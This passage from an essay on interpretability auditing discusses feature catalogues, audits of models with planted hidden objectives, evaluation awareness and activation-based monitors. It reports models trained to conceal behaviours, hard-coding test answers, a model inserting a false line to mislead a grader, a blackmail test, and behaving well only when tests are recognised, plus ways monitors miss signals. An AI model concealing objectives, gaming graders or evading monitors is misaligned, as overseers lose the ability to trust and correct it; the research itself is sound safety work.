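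This defence works well for neural networks, because researchers can intervene on them. In the earlier invented example, subtracting a certain vector reduced concealment far more than subtracting random ones did. Newman's objection doesn't apply to this result, because it concerns one specified vector, one model and one set of prompts, and it could have turned out false, as the corresponding claim did for the random vectors.

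But the objection returns in a milder form when researchers describe the causal structure *between* parts, because they first have to choose the parts. Suppose a model has two activations, x and y, and its tendency to conceal information is

c = x + y

In these terms concealment has two causes. We can also describe the same activations by their sum, s = x + y, and their difference, d = x − y. Concealment, c, then equals s, so it has one cause, and d has no effect on it. Both descriptions are correct, and we can't choose between them by experiment, because each describes every possible intervention accurately. For example, if we raise x by 1 and leave y alone, c rises by 1. In the second description, the same intervention raises s and d by 1 each, and c again rises by 1.

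A fully specified change therefore has the same effect in both descriptions, but the number of causes differs. Frigg points out more generally that one object can have several structures that don't match each other, so there may be no single structure to be a realist about. One response is to accept one true structure for each perspective, although Frigg and Votsis wonder whether that still counts as realism. An auditor can accept this response as long as the report names the variables, but can't safely conclude from a diagram in x and y that two separate mechanisms produce concealment.

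The architecture gives us a reason to prefer neurons to arbitrary combinations of them. The model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which distinguishes a neuron's axis from, for example, a 45-degree mixture of two neurons. Researchers still disagree about whether neurons are also the right units for explaining behaviour, as the argument over Cammarata's essay shows.

### Structuralism and pragmatism about networks

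Little work has applied structural realism directly to the inside of neural networks. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) used a decision tree with three questions to identify which position machine-learning researchers implicitly take. Do they treat neurons or features as things in their own right, or only as nodes in relations? Do they think training discovers structure, or that the design imposes it? If they think training discovers it, do they treat it as a pattern in particular data or as an abstract mathematical object?

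Culcu classified three of five papers as structural idealism, the view that people construct structures to organise and predict experience. The other two fell under two other kinds of structuralism, and none was structural realist. These counts are weak evidence about interpretability research as a whole, because one person did all the coding and chose the papers partly for being accessible without specialist knowledge. The latest paper dates from 2020, before anyone used sparse autoencoders to build feature catalogues of language models. Culcu also suggests a test, which is more useful than the counts. If networks discover real patterns, networks with different architectures should arrive at similar representations. But similar training data might also lead them to the same misleading pattern.

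Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there is one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without regarding only one of these levels as real. On this view, when a larger autoencoder splits one latent into several, the coarse and fine catalogues might both be accurate at their own level, so the split is not necessarily a failure. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different decompositions to suit different jobs.

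Feature catalogues tend to conflate two meanings of "feature". The vehicle is the part of the model that carries information, such as a direction, and the content is what that part represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. An auditor might identify the vehicle of latent 20,117 correctly but mislabel its content, so replacing the label is no reason to delete the saved direction.

A pragmatist, unlike a structural realist, asks only that a catalogue work for its purpose. Bas van Fraassen defended a similar view of scientific theories. He argued that someone who accepts a theory need only believe that it correctly describes what we can observe, and can remain agnostic about the rest. An auditor who takes this attitude to latent 20,117 can use the latent to select transcripts for review without deciding whether the model contains a concealment feature.

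For that job the pragmatist is right, and structural realism adds little. Untested situations are harder. Van Fraassen's standard covers everything observable, including what nobody has observed yet, so a good record on past transcripts isn't enough to meet it. A realist would say a detector that tracks the real cause of concealment should keep working in new situations, while one that tracks a quirk of the test set may not. That is a fair reason to look for mechanisms, but Fresnel's ether shows that success doesn't prove a detector has found one.

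A catalogue that helps reviewers find suspicious transcripts may be useless for showing that a model has no hidden objective. The claim that a catalogue works is therefore incomplete until the auditor has specified the task and tested the catalogue on it.

### Predicting what will last

In hindsight, it is easy to identify Fresnel's equations as the part of his theory worth trusting. Stanford objects that realists need criteria that people could have applied before they knew which parts would survive. Maxwell's case supports this objection. He knew the equations as well as anyone, yet he insisted that light waves required a material ether to carry them. If he could not pick out the dispensable part of his own theory, present researchers may do no better with theirs.

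The same worry applies to the word "structure". If it means whatever survived, then "structure survives" is true by definition and doesn't help an auditor. Frigg and Votsis agree that this definition would make the position trivial, but they doubt that any structural realist accepts it. Worrall treats the survival of structure as a claim to test against history. Some structure may also have survived for practical reasons. Physicists had good reason to keep equations that worked, and interpretability researchers may keep using linear probes partly because the code already exists.

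An auditor can avoid hindsight by writing down predictions before anyone trains a new catalogue. For latent 20,117, the auditor might predict that the label will probably change, that a group of new latents will span nearly the same directions, and that removing this group will reduce concealment by at least 10 percentage points. The second and third predictions could fail, but the saved vector's effect on the unchanged model can't depend on the new catalogue, so the fact that it stays the same is no evidence for structural realism. That effect is a measured result, which van Fraassen could accept too.

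History is a poor guide to how such predictions will turn out. Laudan could draw on centuries of science, whereas interpretability researchers have changed their preferred unit perhaps three times since 2023, and none of those changes is complete. The latest was a return to neurons, which no one would expect from Laudan's pattern.

Suppose all three changes had finished and each had discarded most of the old labels. If the chance of that outcome were 37% per change, three in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). So even three out of three would be compatible with a wide range of long-run rates. The calculation also treats the changes as independent, although many of the same people and ideas were involved in all three.

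Interpretability researchers with the model and enough computing power can decompose it again, whereas historians cannot rerun the nineteenth century to see whether physicists would have reached Fresnel's equations without the ether. The retraining experiments on GPT-2 did this with 96 autoencoders. Such an experiment is better evidence about whether a particular label will last than the history of abandoned theories such as phlogiston.

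## Audits of models with a planted objective

Nobody can say for certain whether an audit of an ordinary model reached the right conclusion, because there is no known answer to check it against. Researchers therefore train a hidden behaviour into a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. Such a model is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. Because the researchers know the answer, they can check whether an audit reached the right conclusion and whether it needed a correct label to do so.

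### Fifty-six models, fourteen behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 of these models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and was trained to have one of 14 behaviours and avoid admitting it. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, some models favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

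The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they used 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, so the training data at this stage described the behaviour but contained no examples of it.

Many of the resulting models confessed when questioned, which would have made the audits too easy. So the researchers collected the confessions, had another model rewrite them to reveal nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. A harsher version, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

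The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it must submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if a judge model accepts any of them. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, or 896 audits per tool.

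Three of the black-box tools change how the target produces text. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside any chat. These tools didn't help when the agent had to write every prompt itself, partly because it often didn't use them. They helped a lot when another model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

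| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| User sampling, automated | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three, not automated | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools did worse than the automated prompts. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On KTO models, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

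This result covers one way of giving an agent a catalogue. The catalogue was Goodfire's, made for the unmodified Llama model, and the agent saw only the latents that were active on 50 fixed prompts. It couldn't look up which latents were active in a conversation where it noticed something odd. The tool also discarded latents with labels about syntax or other low-level patterns, so it could have removed the latent for a hidden trigger, as a filter for stability could.

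Average success rates also varied widely between models. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, the document-trained models with milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, the transcript-trained KTO models, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Automated text completion's 58.0% average came mostly from document-trained models, where it succeeded in more than four-fifths of audits.

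### Two cases from the benchmark

One of the 14 behaviours is to express scepticism about regulating AI whenever a conversation turns to specific legislation. The agent audited a document-trained model with this behaviour and found it in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with either automated prefilling or automated text completion.

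In the audits with the autoencoder, the agent saw labels about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. It then questioned the model about AI policy until the model showed that it opposed regulation of AI in particular. The labels named only a subject, and the agent established the bias through conversations that anyone can repeat without the catalogue. Other tools also led to the same finding more often, so the finding would still hold if a new catalogue had none of those latents.

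The catalogue affected whether the agent found the behaviour at all. If the autoencoder were an auditor's only extra tool and a new version lacked labels about AI policy, the success rate might fall from 8 in 16 back towards 1 in 16. These rates may also overstate how much the extra tools help, because the researchers had tuned the tools on 12 models, including this one.

In another behaviour, the model responds to unsolvable programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the listed test cases and presenting it as a complete solution. The autoencoder showed a relevant latent, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. It needed to give the model an unsolvable problem and run the resulting code on new inputs.

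Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce good evidence without the agent reaching the right conclusion. The gap also occurs without a catalogue. One target became more excitable as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy even though it had summaries that described the behaviour directly. A stronger agent would probably make fewer such mistakes. But a label for competitive programming fits any model that can code, so even a perfect label of that kind leaves the agent with most of the investigation still to do.

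### Finding a motive with a text reader

An auditor can confirm that a model opposes AI regulation by talking to it, but the motive is harder to confirm because several motives can produce the same behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in free text, help with this problem. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier auditing experiment. Its training included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of them and to hide the reason. An auditor succeeds by showing that the target has learned that its odd habits exploit known errors in reward models.

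In earlier audits of a model with this objective, the conclusion depended on the feature catalogue. Agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. This suggested that the successful autoencoder might have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating training data. For the new test, the researchers trained a text reader and a sparse autoencoder on general text without those documents, and gave both to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

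| Auditor's access to training data | Effect of the text reader | Effect of the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12–15% success, against under 3% without it | No reliable gain |
| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text only | No benefit | No reliable gain |

The percentages come from Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The text reader made no difference when agents had the pretraining text, because they could search it for "reward model" and find the invented documents almost at once. Agents with all the training data did worse than those with only the pretraining text, since they mostly searched the data from later training stages. The sparse autoencoder had latents for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

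A rate of 12–15% is still low, and a real audit might not reach it. The researchers trained the reader on a layer where earlier work had already located the concept of reward-model bias. Readers for a later layer described particular habits but did not mention reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

Success in this test also depended more on wording than in the AI regulation case, because the grading rules let a report win by quoting descriptions that presented the model's behaviour as an instance of reward-model bias. The reader had also started as a copy of the target, so its weights already encoded some information about the invented study. It could therefore have mentioned the study even if the activation it was describing contained nothing about it. The answer would be correct either way, but the auditor couldn't conclude from it that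 the motive was active in that conversation.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a reader's statements are plausible. In an experiment from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a reader for Qwen2.5-7B began its training on implausible statements. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary reader, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

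Anthropic advises users to read the descriptions for themes and to look for independent support before fully trusting them. One behavioural test for this target would use the five preferences that the model had read about but was not trained to act on. If the model follows those too, it is probably acting on what it knows about reward models, regardless of what the reader wrote.

### Reference feature atlases

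A new model usually needs a new catalogue, and someone has to label it from scratch. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose labelling one catalogue and reusing it for later models. Their method has four steps:

1. Run several reference models on the same text and train one sparse autoencoder on all their activations. It has a single code z, shared by all the models, and a separate decoder Dᵢ for each, so model i's rebuilt activation is Dᵢz.
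2. Label the shared latents and freeze them. This is the atlas.
3. Run a new model on the same text as the reference models, and fit one linear decoder D that predicts its activation h from the shared code.
4. Train a second, smaller sparse autoencoder on the remainder, r = h − Dz.

The shared code comes only from the reference models, so the remainder is the part of the new model's activation that the fitted decoder can't predict from that code. Suppose two shared latents, for recipes and for chocolate, have strengths 2 and 1 on a sentence, and their fitted directions in the new model are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The prediction is (2, 1, 0). If the new model's activation is (2, 1, 3), the remainder is (0, 0, 3), and the second dictionary needs a latent for the third direction.

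Wu and Che used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, so that Mistral and Qwen could each serve as the new model. They planted three objectives in each of these two models: promoting an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's theory of epicycles, and adding praise for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six tests, the modified model pursued its objective on the audit prompts and never on control prompts.

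For each test, they trained the second dictionary on transcripts of both kinds and ranked its latents by how much more active they were in the audit transcripts. A latent for the planted objective always came first. They also tried an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, on the modified Mistral models. The best relevant latent ranked 12th on average in the ordinary autoencoder and 9th in the crosscoder. Both methods needed 400 million tokens of training for each new model. The atlas needed about 53,000 tokens and 360 transcripts, not counting the one-time work of building it.

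The ranking test is easier than an audit because it starts from prompts that reliably bring out the objective, and anyone who reads a few of those transcripts will notice the behaviour. The six tests show that the method can find which part of a model goes with a known behaviour, but not that it can discover an unknown one. Whether a label ranks first or twelfth matters little to an auditor who reads the top 20 anyway.

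Wu and Che also tried to switch the objectives off by subtracting a weighted sum of the top six latents' directions while the model wrote. The average rate of the planted behaviour was 58.8% at strength 14, 5% at 15 and zero at 16. The rate on the control prompts was zero with or without the intervention, so it doesn't measure whether the answers were still good. The researchers acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic, and a model that writes only generic text would also stop mentioning mousse. Subtracting random directions at the same strength would help to distinguish this effect from switching off the objective.

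The atlas also fits new models less well than reference models. These are the shares of variance left unexplained on ordinary text:

| Model | As a reference model | As the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 |

By this measure, most of a new model's variation is in the remainder, so the second dictionary describes far more than hidden objectives. Wu and Che report a much lower figure, 0.117, for one of the modified Mistral models, possibly because they calculated it differently.

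An atlas can't reveal a fault that all its reference models share, since the shared code would already contain it. Its labels also aren't permanent, because latent numbers in one atlas don't correspond to those in the other, so replacing a reference model requires new training and new labels. An auditor also has to run every reference model on every text in the audit. Nobody has shown that the method works with models much larger than 9 billion parameters, or with objectives less conspicuous than these three.

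### Whether planted objectives resemble natural ones

A tool's success rate on planted objectives is useful for a real audit only if natural objectives are about as hard to find. There is good reason to think many planted ones are easier. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used text readers to describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's. They recovered the secret word that most of their test models had learned to conceal. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuning had left a trace that was visible before the user asked anything. An objective that developed gradually, along with everything else the model learned, might leave no such trace.

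*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the planting method matters. The researchers used seven methods to train 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that nearly all the models showed the quirk about equally often. Tools for reading the models' internals still did far better on some models than on others, and the best planting method for one quirk or tool was often not the best for another. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

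To make one of the seven methods more realistic, the researchers worked the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages instead of fine-tuning a finished model. The resulting models were often harder to interpret. Models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were even harder to interpret.

However, realism doesn't always make a quirk harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, point out that fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities as well as plant a behaviour. They re-examined 19 of the models from the lottery study with the logit lens, a tool that translates a middle layer's activation into likely next words. The quirk was easier to see in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Among medical models with planted biases, a racial bias showed more in models that had kept more medical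 accuracy, while a gender bias showed less in models that had kept more chat quality. These are correlations, but they suggest that no simple correction would convert a hit rate on planted objectives into a hit rate on natural ones.

AuditBench had a fault of this kind at first. About 11% of the KTO training pairs contained a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. Some of the trained models then invented replies from the user, which an auditor could have mistaken for the hidden behaviour. The researchers found the fault by scanning about 11,000 transcripts, then retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

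In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), whose parameter names are misleading. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters a and b. They collected many such experiments and asked another model to predict, from the original transcript and a proposed edit, whether the edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, text readers and sparse autoencoders did not improve the predictions, although the same kinds of tool had helped with planted behaviours.

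The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour but seldom connected them. Text readers explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit made a difference. This resembles the hard-coding case, where the agent saw a relevant label but missed the behaviour.

Planted objectives differ from the case Karvonen and colleagues studied. They asked for the cause of a behaviour that was already visible, and the transcript alone often contains good clues about that. A hidden objective might leave fewer clues in the transcript, so the tools might add more. Even so, auditors shouldn't assume that a hit rate measured on planted behaviours will carry over to natural ones. A natural hidden objective would make a better test, but someone would first have to find one and establish by other means what it was.

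### Keeping labels out of the conclusion

An audit can use a label as a lead without using it as proof. A wrong lead costs a few wasted tests, so the auditor can afford to follow labels that may be inaccurate or may vanish from the next catalogue. Before testing a lead, the auditor should rewrite it as a prediction about behaviour that doesn't mention any latent. Someone investigating the invented latent 20,117, "conceals information from the user", might produce this record:

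| Step | Result | Depends on the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | The latent was active in six conversations about subscriptions | Yes |
| Prediction | The assistant leaves out the cancellation fee when it is selling a subscription | No |
| Behaviour | It left out the fee in 70 of 200 sales conversations, and in 4 of 200 where it had nothing to sell | No |
| Intervention | Subtracting the saved vector reduced 70 to 35; random vectors gave 66 to 72 | No |
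| Explanation | The assistant has a general tendency to conceal things | Yes |

If the next catalogue has no such latent, the auditor needs to withdraw only the explanation. The lead stays in the record as an account of how the audit began. Without the last column, a later reader would have to work out which conclusions to withdraw. Wu and Che recommend a similar report, with separate entries for features, behaviour, interventions and scope. The column would be a small addition to that report.

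A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test may never show the behaviour an auditor is looking for, and the reward-model case shows that behaviour alone can reveal little about a motive. The auditor may therefore have to rely on internal evidence. If the conclusion depends on a label or a text reader's description, the auditor should say so in the report and expect to review the conclusion when the method changes.

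When an audit finds nothing, the report should state how often the same tools find planted behaviours. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If an audit has hit rate h and never raises a false alarm, the chance after it finds nothing is

0.1(1 − h) / (1 − 0.1h)

With the 58.0% average for automated text completion, this is about 4.5%. With the 22.2% average for the hardest group of models, it is 8.0%, so the audit has hardly changed the estimate. The report should therefore give the hit rate for each type of target and the overall average, and say which type the audited model is likely to resemble.

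Repeating an audit may help less than expected. If each chat-only audit had an independent 35.5% chance of finding the behaviour, at least one of five would find it 89% of the time. But only one of 16 chat-only audits of the model described earlier found its opposition to AI regulation. At that rate, at least one of five would find it about 28% of the time.

The formula also assumes that an audit never reports a hidden objective in a model that has none. If it did so for half of such models, an audit with a 58% hit rate that found nothing would lower the chance of a hidden objective only from 10% to 8.5%. AuditBench can't be used to measure this false-alarm rate, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour and the agent must always submit ten guesses. Auditors who want to report a negative result would need to run the same procedure on models without a planted behaviour, and let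 the agent answer that it found nothing.

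## Monitors and investigations on models in use

Developers also use these tools on models they are about to release or have already released. These models have no planted objective to check against, so investigators have to confirm each finding in some other way. If they can confirm it without the tool that suggested it, the finding can still hold after the tool is replaced.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

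Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and the model's system card lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features among the tools Anthropic tried. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe what their text readers, called natural language autoencoders, added to the audit.

One investigation looked at early training versions of the model, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In a transcript that ended in Russian, the text reader's descriptions referred to Russian from early in the prompt. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references started before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts that each switched to a different language, the descriptions named the right language well before the switch and hardly ever named any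 other foreign language.

This suggested a fault in the training data. Someone might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies untranslated, which would have taught the model to look for signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found training examples of this kind. After that, the evidence for the explanation was the data itself, which people at Anthropic could check without a text reader.

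A model's motives are harder to confirm than its actions. In an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers found a training transcript in which the model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The text reader's descriptions mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. The false line is visible in the script, but the explanation for it comes only from the descriptions, since the model's own output didn't mention a grader.

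To study this kind of behaviour, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, then had a user ask for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, turned the edit into a steering vector as in the rabbit example, and added the vector at a single token. Odd answers were then more common than with random vectors. This is better evidence than the rabbit experiment, where the edited text included "mouse", because this edit contained no odd number for the model to copy. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and sampling settings, and it did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. An auditor recording this result would need to save the exact prompt and sampling settings along with the vector.

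### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only because it is being tested. Auditors usually notice that a model has recognised a test when the model mentions it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the testers check whether it blackmails him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and expressed no suspicion in its written reasoning, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

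To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the text reader describe the activation at each one. A grading model then judged whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%.

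The researchers applied this measure to sixteen evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, and to transcripts from ordinary use. Two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, counted as aware, and they took this 4% as an approximate noise floor. Measured awareness was above 5% on ten of the sixteen evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said that it might be in a test. Stated awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail evaluation.

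Two transcripts out of 50 are too few to set a noise floor precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a reading slightly above 5% means little. The floor also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If false flags were independent and equally likely at every token, sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise the floor from 4% to about 15%.

Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure may therefore pick up text that is about tests or resembles a known benchmark, whether or not the model treats its own situation as a test. One description that counted as aware was "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a public set of programming problems. A model could recognize that format without drawing any conclusion about whether it is being tested.

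Nobody can look up whether Opus 4.6 took a given prompt for a test. The researchers instead made changes that should have made this more or less likely:

- They computed a vector from the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a matched prompt that didn't. Adding this vector raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered it.
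- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just run the sample in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The steering result is weaker than the realistic-prompt result because adding a direction associated with talk of testing could make a text reader mention tests without changing how the model interprets its situation. The realistic prompts avoid this problem because nobody altered the activations directly, but they also removed the benchmark format, which the text reader may have been responding to.

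The researchers advise using the measure only to compare conditions. A reading of 20% does not mean that 20% of the time the model believes it is in a test. On the blackmail evaluation, the measure was lower than the awareness the model expressed in words, partly because a sample of 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand will usually miss a short remark. Even the descriptions of tokens right beside the remark didn't mention a test.

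### Subtracting awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5

Awareness of tests had made an audit of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, useless. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests dropped to 0% because, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising the tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations during the tests, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

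In this account, subtracting one vector produced the useful result. Such a vector, like the one for Opus 4.6, can simply be the difference between activations on two sets of prompts. Computing it requires no feature list or labels, so a new catalogue would not change the 8% figure. Google DeepMind's team uses the case to support its shift to practical problems, and Neel Nanda opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with it.

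The 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. The subtraction removed only some of the awareness, so the rate without any awareness might be higher. The vector might also represent something besides awareness, such as general caution. Subtracting it would then have made the model behave worse than it would without the intervention.

The audit of Opus 4.6 had the same ambiguity. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the system card's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts. This could mean that the model would allow more misuse in real conditions than the tests suggested. Anthropic also offered another interpretation, that the model recognises misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, and that it would do this in real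 conditions too.

As thezvi remarks, researchers should be able to find out which is right. One way would be to subtract the vector while the model responds to genuine harmful requests from ordinary traffic. If the model then complied more often, subtracting the vector would be removing a safeguard that normally works outside tests.

### Monitors in production

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely. The team now prefers work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that monitors which read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may be getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written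 reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to each incident.

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

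Natural language autoencoders are hard to use as monitors partly because they need so much computation. They write about 500 tokens for every activation they describe, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A monitor that uses one would therefore have to sample tokens. If the only sign of trouble is in 20 tokens out of 5,000, a random sample of 50 includes at least one of them about 18% of the time. A linear probe needs only one weighted sum per token, so a monitor can run it on all of them.

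### Telling true accounts from close false ones

A text reader is usually judged by how well a second network can rebuild the activation from its description. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether someone who reads the description can tell a true account of the conversation from a false one that closely resembles it, which is closer to what a monitor has to do.

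The test used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B, with about 95 real chat conversations for each, and went as follows:

1. A language model read a conversation and wrote a short true account of one aspect of it, such as what the user had asked for.
2. The same model rewrote this account into as many as eight rivals, each with one or two claims changed. "Trademark" might become "copyright".
3. Filters removed any rival whose new words appeared in the conversation. A rival also had to lose to the true account in the eyes of a judge who had read the conversation, whichever of the two came first.
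4. A monitor ranked the accounts, using the text reader's description, the activation itself or the transcript as its only evidence.

The score A is the share of rivals that rank below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. But a monitor might spot the true account without any evidence, since all the rivals are edits of it. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from the wrong conversation, which gives a floor F, and reported the gain

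(A − F) / (1 − F)

With a floor of 0.56 and a score of 0.615, the gain is 0.055/0.44, or about 12%. A gain of 100% would mean that the true account always ranked first. These are the gains when the monitor was a language model:

| Evidence | Gain |
|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder's description, Qwen | 12% |
| Natural language autoencoder's description, Gemma | About 25% |
| Activation oracle's description, Gemma | 19% |
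| Logit lens, both models | At most 7% |
| Transcript, both models | 92–100% |

The descriptions worked much better for matching accounts to conversations. When the false accounts came from other conversations, monitors that used Qwen's descriptions, or its activations through the reconstructor, had gains of 58–74%. So the descriptions usually show what a conversation is about, but a monitor can rarely use them to check a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude, where claims about themes were true more often than claims about specifics. For example, one description for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

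The test is harsher than a careful investigation would be. Each description came from a single token near the end of the conversation. Anthropic's researchers instead look for claims that recur across several tokens, which they found more likely to be true. The activation oracle was prompted only with "Describe this text." and applied to a layer it wasn't trained on, so it could probably score higher than 19%. Both models are also much smaller than the ones Anthropic audits.

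The text readers also could not have outperformed the transcript here. Denamganaï proves that when the conversation settles a question, an activation can't contain more information about the answer than the transcript does, and a text reader's description of that activation can't contain more than the activation itself. But auditors want text readers to find information that the transcript leaves out.

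### Why good reconstruction does not certify meaning

Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and h an activation. Now swap the words "conceals" and "discloses" in everything V writes, and have R swap them back before it starts. If σ stands for the swap, the new pair produces

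R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The rebuilt activation is unchanged for every h, so every reconstruction score is unchanged too. But a person who reads the new descriptions learns the opposite of the truth about concealment. The argument works for any reversible rewording, and it resembles the earlier point that one can remix a sparse autoencoder's code without affecting the reconstruction.

The proof doesn't show that training produces such pairs. In Anthropic's paraphrasing tests, the reconstructor seemed to rely on ordinary meanings. Denamganaï tested for private codes by using each model's reconstructor on the other model's descriptions. The outside reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own on Qwen's descriptions, but worse than Gemma's own in some tests on Gemma's. This suggests that Gemma's descriptions use a partly private code, but such a code did not explain why the monitors did so poorly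 with close rivals.

### The hint test

In the experiment most relevant to auditors, Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt and asked whether the hint had caused the answer. The transcript doesn't show this, because a model that picks the hinted answer might have picked it anyway. Denamganaï therefore checked by running the same question again without the hint.

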